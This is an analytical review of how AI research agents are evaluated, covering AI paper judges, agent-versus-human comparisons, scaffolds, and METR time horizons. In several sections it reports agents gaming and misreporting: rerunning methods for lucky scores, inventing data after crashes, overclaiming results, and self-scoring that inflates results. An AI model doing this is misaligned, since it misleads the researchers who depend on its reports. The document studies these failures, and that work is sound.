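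The opposite error, accepting bad papers, matters more when good papers are rare. Suppose that 5% of an agent's papers are good, and that a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 papers, it accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 190 of the 950 bad ones, so the share of accepted papers that are good is

45 / (45 + 190) ≈ 19%.

This judge is right about 80.5% of the papers. A judge that rejected everything would be right about 95% but would never accept a good one, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the two judges. At least half of the accepted papers would be good only if the judge accepted no more than 4.7% of the bad ones.

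A second judge with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Requiring both to accept would leave about 40 good papers and 38 bad ones, or 52% good. But if polished writing misleads both judges, they will accept many of the same bad papers. If their verdicts always match, the share of accepted papers that are good stays at 19%.

Real judges can be much weaker than this. ResearchArena estimated from the Stanford reviewer's reviews that it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those ICLR had rejected. If 5% of papers were good and a judge accepted good and bad papers at those rates, only about 7% of the papers it accepted would be good. A developer who rewarded a model for each accepted paper would be rewarding bad papers about 93% of the time.

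## How often human researchers make the same mistakes

Human researchers also skip baselines, give up on good ideas and overstate their results, so a count of agents' failures is hard to interpret without a human rate for comparison. Fei and colleagues found overclaiming in 78% of their 800 agent runs, but nobody has audited 800 human projects in the same way. We therefore can't tell whether agents overclaim about as often as the people they learned from or much more often.

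### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same task, time, tools, feedback and number of attempts, but few studies do this. In the shadow evaluations, the original authors had spent months on questions that the agents were seeing for the first time. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye compared agents with a single published success.

Knowing the project matters most in short tests. A person new to a codebase may need an hour or two just to read it, while an agent can read it in minutes, so a two-hour test partly measures reading speed.

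Pay and selection also affect the result. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had both problems when it tested whether AI tools make software developers faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. The developers who remain may be those who gain least from AI, which would make the measured benefit too low. Tests that compare agents with unaided people have a similar problem, because the people willing to work unaided may not be typical researchers, and most researchers no longer work unaided.

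### RE-Bench and the effect of time

RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, came closer than most comparisons to testing humans and AI agents on equal terms. It has seven machine learning engineering tasks, such as speeding up a GPU program or repairing a damaged model, and a program scores the results. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. In 18% of these attempts the expert made no measurable progress, and in 24% the expert matched or beat a strong reference solution.

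Whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over separate attempts, so this result doesn't show what one person would achieve in four days of continuous work. But an evaluator who had tested only at two hours would have wrongly concluded that agents also outperform experts on longer projects.

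Those scores are now out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) later used the same tasks to estimate how long a task agents can handle. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot on a task much like one of the seven, speeding up a fine-tuning script. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model and eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Since nobody worked without AI, the pilot compares models as assistants and can't show whether people still overtake agents when both have more time.

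### Thirty human ideas against a team of agents

Anthropic has since published a comparison that the agents won easily. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks. Public tests already measure all ten. Each training method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the untreated model and a perfect result, or given zero if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

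Twenty-eight human researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven problems, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%.

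The two sides worked under very different conditions:

| | Researchers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Up to 8 hours each | Five agents for up to 48 hours |
| Methods tested per problem | About 4 | About 150 |
| Scores seen while working | None | After every method |
| Cost per hour | $150 | About $4, excluding GPUs |

The number of attempts alone could explain the result. Suppose people and agents had equally good ideas, and agents learned nothing from their scores. With 150 agent methods and about 4.3 human ideas per problem, the best one would come from an agent 150 / 154.3 ≈ 97% of the time. The agents would then have a little over an 80% chance (0.97⁷) of winning on all seven problems.

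The agents also had the advantage of feedback, because they learned after each attempt whether they had passed the check on general abilities. That check missed most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The agents' winning methods lowered the models' scores for following instructions on all ten problems, by as much as 12 points, and still passed. A researcher submitting a single idea couldn't find out how large a drop would still pass. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero.

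Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, and they say the agents' best score is biased upwards. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. They interpret the study as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in numbers people can't match, which seems right.

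Another part of the study gives better evidence about the ideas themselves. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from directions the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents given a human idea were free to abandon it, and all the agents had read the same survey of earlier work, so the human ideas may have added little to what the agents already knew. An AI judge also rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas (39 against 36 for flattery, and 42 against 41 for power seeking). AI judges are unreliable on novelty, but these scores don't support the view that agents recombine known methods while people invent new ones, at least when the people have a single day.

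### A week of tuning against 800 agent-hours

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave people more time but a narrower task, which was to find ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days.

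The human researchers were setting a baseline by tuning existing methods. The agents could invent new methods, started with the researchers' code, and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. They also worked for a combined 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112.

The agents' best method carried over to other subjects fairly well. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human baseline was about half as high. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that a better way of eliciting the model's judgments would have helped. Nobody tested the human-tuned methods at that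 scale, so the result doesn't show whether they would have done better.

Neither study could show what people do better over a long project, such as noticing that an approach has failed and replacing it. A researcher who spends a day proposing one idea has no results to respond to. A fairer version of the August study would give five researchers 48 hours each and the same scoring system. At $150 an hour, this would cost $36,000 per problem, compared with roughly $1,000 for the agents before GPU costs. That difference helps explain why such comparisons are rare.

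### Mistakes in published papers

Checking published papers for mistakes is a less expensive way to compare agents with human researchers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, in 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. The program flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that might change how a reader interprets the results. For example, one paper gave the size of its dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

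Human checkers confirmed 83.2% of a sample of 316 mistakes that the program flagged. The program found 60% of the errors that the researchers planted in other papers. It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, so if real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the true average is about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or 6.5 per paper.

The average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Some recent authors will have written with AI help, so the older papers are a better measure of human error.

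These figures can't be compared directly with those for agents, where roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers in a paper lacked support from the right source. That audit used the agents' files, while Bianchi and colleagues had only the published text, so a human paper could pass their check even if every number came from the wrong run. Human papers contain plenty of errors too, but we won't know how the rates compare until somebody audits human authors' logs and code in the same way.

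*To Err Is Human* also leaves out experimental design, which matters more for open-ended research. Older studies cover some of this. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor, who later joined the shadow evaluations team, and Arvind Narayanan listed 294 papers in 17 fields that were affected by test data leaking into training. The list includes only known cases, so it doesn't give an error rate.

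In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tested claimed gains directly by trying to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simpler methods often beat six of those. Many of the original gains had come from comparisons with weak or poorly tuned baselines. The problem may be worse in recommendation research than in other fields, but experts wrote these papers, and they passed peer review.

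### When two committees read the same paper

Peer reviewers also make inconsistent judgments. In two NeurIPS experiments, pairs of committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on 43 of 166 (25.9%) in 2014 and on 23.0% in 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). Committees that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would disagree on about 35%.

The 2014 committees agreed on accepted papers only about half of the time, though *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) notes that random choices would have agreed 23.5% of the time. The 2021 committees agreed on almost none of the top papers. One picked 29 of the shared papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common.

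These figures give a human standard for the AI judges in the previous section. If both 2021 committees accepted 22.7% of papers, each accepted about 49% of the papers that the other accepted and 15% of those that the other rejected. The Stanford reviewer accepted an estimated 76% and 52%, respectively. So it rejected fewer good papers, but a human committee's acceptance was much stronger evidence that a paper was good. Each committee was 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper that the other accepted as one that the other rejected. For the AI reviewer, the ratio was 1.5.

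One rejection therefore says little about a borderline paper, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

### What happens when failed human attempts count

Human failures can also distort measurements of what agents can do. METR summarises an agent's ability as its time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. To get the human time for each task, METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed.

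Suppose five people attempt a task. Three finish in 4, 5 and 6 hours, and two give up after 10. The official figure is the average of the successful attempts, which is 5 hours. If the other two would each have needed at least 10 hours, the average over all five would be at least 7, so an agent that completes the task has done a job at least 40% longer than the official figure.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking people's failed attempts into account raises agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The standard figures therefore make people look better relative to agents than they are. Other uncertainties are larger. For example, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ from one another. The time it takes for horizons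 to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is far more reliable than any single comparison with people. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested.

Human data are scarcest for long tasks, which include most research. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its collection that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives the example of a task whose easy version METR listed at 18 hours and hard version at 10.

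The 50% threshold is questionable because people succeed at different rates on tasks of different lengths. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares models with people's reliability and argues that a fixed threshold probably understates progress. The argument is reasonable, but the number in the title shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because the author concedes that the current human data are too weak to predict when models will match people.

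### Which failures people share

Human researchers also commonly use weak baselines. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found them in papers by experienced researchers who could have used stronger ones, and agents learned from a literature that contains many such papers.

Selective reporting is common too, though harder to count in people because nobody logs every experiment a researcher runs. In *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (2009), Fanelli pooled surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and up to a third admitted to other questionable practices. In the August study, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, 26 of which involved rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Many researchers would recognise that temptation. But an older Claude model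 did something like inventing data after a crash in eight of ten MLR-Bench tasks, far more often than any survey suggests for people, even allowing for scientists who don't admit it.

Human researchers also search narrowly, but agents repeat one another more. In the August study, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. One researcher may be just as attached to a favourite method, but researchers have different favourites, so a field can still try many approaches. Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same approaches.

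Human researchers seem least likely to share the agents' mistake of leaving most of a time budget unused. People abandon projects early, but usually because they have something better to do with their time. An agent that stops two hours into a ten-hour run gains nothing from the other eight. The human experts in RE-Bench also kept benefiting from extra time, more than the agents did. The difference is likely but unproven, because no study has given people the same long budget, let them stop whenever they liked and recorded when they did. Such a study would be cheap by this field's standards, since it would need only a timer and the tasks that agents already use.

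## How much the scaffold changes the outcome

An agent may stop a project early only because its scaffold lets it, whereas a person who does so has usually decided to. Many other failures could also come from the scaffold. Under this explanation, the model can already do the research but lacks the tools, memory, search or budget to show it. If so, better elicitation (more work on prompts, scaffold and budget to get a model's best performance) should remove the failures without changing the model.

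### What the explanation predicts

If the scaffold causes an agent's failures, the same model should do much better in a better scaffold, and its failures should change from one scaffold to another. It would be evidence against this explanation if a failure persisted when one model ran in several well-built scaffolds, with budget to spare and a clear opportunity to avoid the mistake.

A new scaffold can improve results without revealing an ability the agent already had. Suppose an agent tests a learning-rate schedule with a single run and reports noise as an improvement. If a tool that shows how much results vary between seeds leads the agent to repeat its runs, the agent had the judgment and lacked only the information. If the scaffold instead repeats every winning run ten times and rejects gains that don't hold up, the report improves just as much, but the judgment belongs to the person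 who wrote the rule. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants a working system, but it does matter for predicting how the agent will handle problems the scaffold's designer didn't foresee, which are common in open-ended research.

### The parts of a scaffold

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research agent as a search through possible solutions. The scaffold picks an earlier solution, applies an operator to it, scores the result and repeats. An operator is one kind of step, usually a prompt to the model. Scaffolds for whole research projects often add helper agents and reviewers.

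| Part | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Search procedure | Chooses which earlier solution to work on next | Whether the agent keeps patching one approach |
| Operators | Draft a new solution, debug a broken one or improve a working one | The quality of each step |
| Scoring | Estimates how good each solution is | Whether the agent keeps the right one |
| Memory | Selects what the model sees of earlier attempts | Whether it repeats mistakes |
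| Helper agents | Work in parallel or with an empty context window | How many approaches get a trial |
| Reviewers | Criticise results and drafts | Whether flaws come to light |
| Stop rule | Ends the run | How much of the budget goes unused |

The simplest search procedure is greedy, meaning that it always works on the best solution so far. Monte Carlo tree search also returns to branches it has rarely tried. It picks the branch v with the highest value of

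Q(v) + c × √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where Q(v) is the average score in that branch, N(v) is the number of visits to it, N(u) is the number of visits to the point where the branches split, and c sets how much the search explores. For example, suppose that of 20 visits, 16 went to branch A, which averages 0.80, and 4 went to branch B, which averages 0.70. With c = 0 the search picks A. With c = 0.25, A is worth 0.908 and B 0.916, so the search tries B again.

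### One model in three scaffolds

In an early controlled comparison, *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) gave agents 24 hours for each of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build predictive models. GPT-4o won a medal in 0.8% of attempts in the MLAB scaffold, 4.4% in OpenHands and 8.7% in AIDE, which was built for such competitions. Switching from MLAB to AIDE therefore raised the medal rate about elevenfold, while replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview in AIDE roughly doubled it, to 16.9%.

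Some of the obstacles came from the scaffolds. OpenHands and MLAB often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out or the model had produced 500 solutions. MLAB also filled its context window by opening files thousands of lines long.

A scaffold can offer a resource that the model doesn't use. Chan and colleagues read logs from runs with a second GPU and found that GPT-4o never tried to use it. Agents also often didn't use a tool for checking that their submissions were valid, even though the prompts encouraged it.

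### Operators, search and scoring

Toledo and colleagues, a team led from Meta, varied the scaffold's parts separately on 22 of these competitions, mainly with the model DeepSeek R1. With AIDE's operators and greedy search, the agent won medals in 39.8% of attempts. Using more elaborate search procedures or removing AIDE's memory made little difference. The team then wrote new operators that showed the model only the relevant earlier attempts, adjusted how complex a solution to ask for, and encouraged more reasoning. These operators raised the medal rate to 45.5% with greedy search and to about 47% with tree search. Most of the paper's headline gain, from 39.6% to 47.7%, therefore came from the operators.

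Two other effects were larger. Moving AIDE with o1-preview into the team's software environment raised its medal rate from 35.2% to 45.9%, although the team's GPUs were also more powerful than those in the original test. If the agents had chosen their final submissions by the hidden test scores, their medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Agents can't see those scores in practice, but the gap shows that they often found better solutions than the ones they submitted.

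The follow-up paper *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by having the scaffold, rather than the agent, score every solution in the same way on hidden data. The scaffold then chose the final submission using a separate hidden portion of the data. The researchers also removed one component at a time from the full system and ran each version on 30 competitions. Each version's score is its average percentile rank against the human competitors, with a standard error of 3 to 4 points.

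| Version | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with Gemini 3.0 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Each step is a single prompt, with no helper agents | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Workers do not build on earlier solutions | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU in place of eight | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Agents score their own solutions | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

External scoring added 15 points after 24 hours, compared with 9.7 points from the newer model. When agents scored their own work, lucky data splits and bugs in the scoring code produced falsely high scores, and the search then built on them. The share of gold medals after 24 hours hardly changed, at 32.2% with external scoring and 30.7% without. This suggests that external scoring mainly prevented bad choices and did less to help agents find excellent solutions.

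Helper agents added 5.5 points after 3 hours but only 2.3 after 72, which is within the noise. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that single-prompt steps are inefficient but don't put a hard limit on what the system can achieve. Eight workers that didn't share their results did about as well as one worker with a record of earlier solutions, so adding workers adds little if each starts from nothing.

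The differences between complete systems are even larger. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list published results for several systems that used Gemini 3.0 on the same competitions. With one GPU each, Toledo and colleagues' older system averaged the 39.5th percentile, while the newer FM-Agent 2.0 averaged the 69.6th. Developers can tune a scaffold to a public benchmark, so part of this gap may not carry over to other work. A poor scaffold can also hide improvements in the models. *MARS* (2026) reports a comparison in which replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in AIDE raised the medal rate only from 15.6% to 17.8%, a difference that could be noise.

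*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also found large differences between scaffolds with the same model, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that a skill that depends so much on the scaffold isn't robust, so developers should train it into the model. Both interpretations fit the results, since the model shows the skill with some scaffolds but not reliably across them.

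The best design also varies with the benchmark. Monte Carlo tree search did best in tests by Toledo and colleagues, but their tree-search agent tied for last in Zou and colleagues' FML-bench comparison, where every agent used GPT-5.4. It had a gain of 0.132, compared with 0.178 for AIDE. Zou and colleagues had replaced each agent's code editor and supporting tools with shared ones, which may have removed part of the tree-search agent's advantage.

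### Commercial scaffolds

In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found that AI companies' own scaffolds, despite the work put into them, had no advantage over the simple ones that evaluators use. METR usually runs models in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results, or in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resampled its data and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

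This seems to conflict with the elevenfold difference in MLE-bench, but the comparisons differ in two ways. METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each model using a small set of practice tasks and fixes spurious failures before the main test. Kaggle competitions also give an agent a score for comparing hundreds of attempts, so a good search procedure has more information to use. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, so its result may not hold for research projects that take days.

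A scaffold can also cause failures. Claude Code prompts the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may avoid reopening items it has already ticked off, in which case the to-do list made it less likely to backtrack.

### Scaffolds that agents improve

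Kirgis and colleagues describe two projects in which agents improve the scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and uses their scores on two coding benchmarks to decide which agents to keep. AIDE2, from the company Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop. An outer loop tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the changes that score better. Kirgis and colleagues list Weco's work among the cases where agents have outperformed human experts.

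Both methods need a score to decide which changes to keep. For open-ended research, that score would have to come from an AI judge or from slow and expensive expert reviews. If a judge gave polished papers higher scores, the process would favor scaffolds that produce polished papers, whether or not the research had improved. Testing changes on separate benchmarks, as AIDE2 does, helps prevent tuning to one set of tasks but wouldn't correct a fault in the judge.

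### More tokens

The token budget is the easiest part of the setup to change. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in March 2026 that success on its cybersecurity tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same absolute amount. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 10 to 20 million tokens gains 3 points, and gaining 3 more requires another 20 million.

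AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, extends this to other kinds of work. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated that the longest tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time were about 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a test with a low token limit understates both what current models can do and how fast they are improving.

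AISI found that the smallest number of tokens any agent needed for a task grew as a power of the time the task takes a skilled person, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so some failures on those tasks that appear to show a lack of ability happen because the agent ran out of tokens.

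More tokens help little when an agent gets weak feedback. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when the agent can check its work, for example by running code. Agents can't do this for many open research questions, so extra computation should help less there, although AISI did not test any.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a curve may flatten either because more computation doesn't help or because the test procedure prevents the agent from using it. In the shadow evaluations, for example, Opus 4.8 left more than half of its model budget unspent, so doubling that budget would probably have changed nothing, whether or not further work would have helped. Unspent budget can't be the whole problem, though, because an outer loop that made GPT-5.6 Sol continue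 didn't rescue its paper.

### Whether the fault lies in the model

Fei and colleagues found the same failure patterns across all eight pairings of model and scaffold in AutoResearchEval, their collection of 800 runs. They conclude that most of the failures come from the models rather than from any particular scaffold. In their view, the models lack a "metacognitive loop", the habit of checking their results, revising them when they don't hold up, and questioning the approach.

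The design can't show how much the scaffold changes the outcome, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Six of the eight models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. The runs therefore show mainly what happens when the model changes and the scaffold stays the same. Opus 4.8 received the fewest failure labels from the judge (1,396), only 23% fewer than Qwen3.7-max, which received the most (1,818). Both ran in Claude Code. The same failures may recur across models because the models share a deficit, or because every setup let the agent review its own work and submit it regardless of the result.

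Invented results are an exception. The judge found them in 3 of Opus 4.8's runs and 36 of Qwen3.7-max's. Both models used the same scaffold and tasks, so the model must account for most of this difference.

Fei and colleagues' analysis also suggests that scaffolds could prevent many failures. They say agents are already able to catch unsupported claims and only need to be required to compare the report with the files. They also think a system could reject a report until the agent fixes a flaw that its own review has identified. Unsupported claims make up about 21% of all their failure labels, and failures to judge results or act on that judgment make up about 17%, so a scaffold could in principle block nearly two-fifths of the failures. For the largest group, which includes overclaiming and swapping in an easier measure, they recommend checks that the agent doesn't control, which a scaffold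 could also provide.

They think an agent's failure to come up with a second hypothesis can't be fixed from outside, because a checker would have nothing to compare with the first. This is true of a checker that only reads the agent's files. But a scaffold could have a fresh helper agent, or a different model, propose rival hypotheses before any experiment begins. Whether those hypotheses would be any good depends on the models, and the study didn't test it.

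Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to fix the failures by changing the scaffold. A direct test would run Opus 4.8 on the 100 tasks twice, once as before and once with a rule that blocks any report the agent's own review has found unsound. That would take 200 runs, a quarter of the number they have already done. The Codex rerun of the shadow evaluations doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect, because it changed the model as well.

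### Which failures a scaffold can fix

Scaffolds help most with failures that a program can detect, such as stopping with time remaining, reporting a number that matches no result file, or choosing a solution whose winning score disappears on hidden data. They also help a lot when the task supplies a reliable score, because the search can then make up for many poor decisions.

Scaffolds help least when the agent needs a better idea or a better experiment. A rule can block an unsound report, but the agent can satisfy the rule by withdrawing the claim, much as agents in the shadow evaluations responded to criticism by adding caveats. The paper would then be honest but wouldn't answer the research question. That is still better than an unsound report because it wastes less of the reader's time.

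A scaffold can partly fix an agent's failure to backtrack at the project level. The agent that Lim and colleagues studied rejected every suggested change of strategy but did well when a human told it to switch, so part of the problem was that it didn't decide to switch on its own. On a scored task, a scaffold can make that decision, as Zou and colleagues' adaptive agent did when its score stalled. An open research question has no such score, so a scaffold would have to force the change after a set time or when a reviewer called for it, and would sometimes end a line of work that was about to succeed.

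## Which failures faded from 2024 to 2026

A better model may eliminate some failures that a scaffold can't fix. Few researchers have tested which ones by running old and new models on the same tasks in the same scaffold and counting each kind of failure. METR's original paper on time horizons includes a useful count, but it compares only two models.

### Failed runs by GPT-4 and o1

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) categorized failed runs from a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and from o1, OpenAI's later reasoning model.

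| Cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 failed runs) | o1 (32 failed runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoned the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Reasoning or mental arithmetic was wrong | 6 | 7 |
| Plan or choice of tool was poor | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall in repeated actions is probably real. If the two models had the same underlying rate, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time. The corresponding figure for the rise in abandoned tasks is about 7%.

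Part of that rise also occurred because repeated actions nearly disappeared as a cause of failure, so the other causes make up a larger share of what is left. Among failed runs without repeated actions, GPT-4 abandoned the task in 8 of 19 (42%) and o1 in 16 of 30 (53%). Kwa and colleagues also point out that o1 solved more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. The count is therefore good evidence that repeated actions became less common, but weak evidence that abandoning tasks became more common. METR's category covers abandoned tasks, so it is closer to premature stopping than to dropping a single idea.

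The tasks were well-specified software problems that a program could score. Both models still seemed to struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to search for relevant information, as is usual in research.

### Change by failure

The table adds evidence from other studies, placed by publication year. A dash means there is no usable figure, and "not measured" means nobody has compared older and newer models.

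| Failure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | — | 12 of 31 failed runs with GPT-4, 2 of 32 with o1 | No unresolved error loops in the shadow evaluations | Faded |
| Getting stuck on published code | Best score of 19% on CORE-Bench's hardest version | 33% with GPT-4.1 | All 39 tasks in a corrected version | Faded |
| Stopping the project early | Common in two of three scaffolds on MLE-bench | Common in PaperBench | Common in PostTrainBench | Unchanged |
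| Inventing data | — | 8 of 10 MLR-Bench tasks | 3 of 100 runs with Opus 4.8, 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-max | Reduced |
| Code that differs from the reported method | — | More than half of the papers checked in MLR-Bench | 0% of checks with GPT-6 Astra, up to 84% with other agents | Reduced in the newest models |
| Overclaiming | — | — | 78% of 800 research runs, but far less in newer models' coding reports | Reduced in coding |
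| Failing to learn from practice | — | — | No gain at a board game in July, clear gains by October | Reduced |
| Dropping a good idea too soon | — | — | Cases in Agon and InnovationEval, but no rates | Not measured |
| Searching narrowly | — | — | 98% of agents' methods against flattery used one approach | Not measured |
| Keeping a failing strategy | — | — | Strategy changed between 2% of consecutive training runs | Not measured |
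| Choosing weak experiments | — | — | Experts rejected both papers in the shadow evaluations | Not measured |

The agent gets an error message in the two failures that faded most clearly. Almost no figures from before 2026 exist for most failures of research judgment, so those failures may have declined a lot since 2024 without anybody recording it.

Agents tend to stop early, but Fable 5 worked on the NanoGPT speedrun for a week, so some newer agents can persist when every run returns a score.

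Even the better-supported verdicts are uncertain, because the tests, scaffolds and budgets changed along with the models. GPT-5's score on CORE-Bench more than tripled when evaluators put the same model in a different scaffold and corrected the tasks. Agents in MLR-Bench made up results after their experiments failed, so the fall in invented data may be partly because agents' code now runs more often, rather than because they are more honest.

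Larger token budgets can also make newer models look better than they are. AISI estimates that the best models can complete tasks about seven times as long when given twenty times as many tokens. If an evaluator gave a new model twenty times the old model's budget, the extra tokens alone could account for up to a sevenfold gain in task length. But evaluators also replace tasks that agents have learned to solve, and the harder new tasks make the remaining failures look more persistent than they are.

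### How METR computes a time horizon

Time horizons avoid some of these problems by putting many models on one scale. METR averages the successful human times with a geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. In the original study, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For the RE-Bench tasks, success meant matching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

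METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. For example, an agent with a horizon of 2 hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has a 77% chance on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an 8-hour one. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. This fivefold gap is typical of the original results, where horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

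A model with a 2-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some 2-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When METR gave contractors some real problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. At that rate, a 2-hour horizon corresponds to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

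Between 2019 and early 2025, horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of this increase to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which fits the fall in repeated actions. They also rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes on its own. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly. This is some evidence that progress extends to messy tasks, although a program could score even the messiest tasks in the study.

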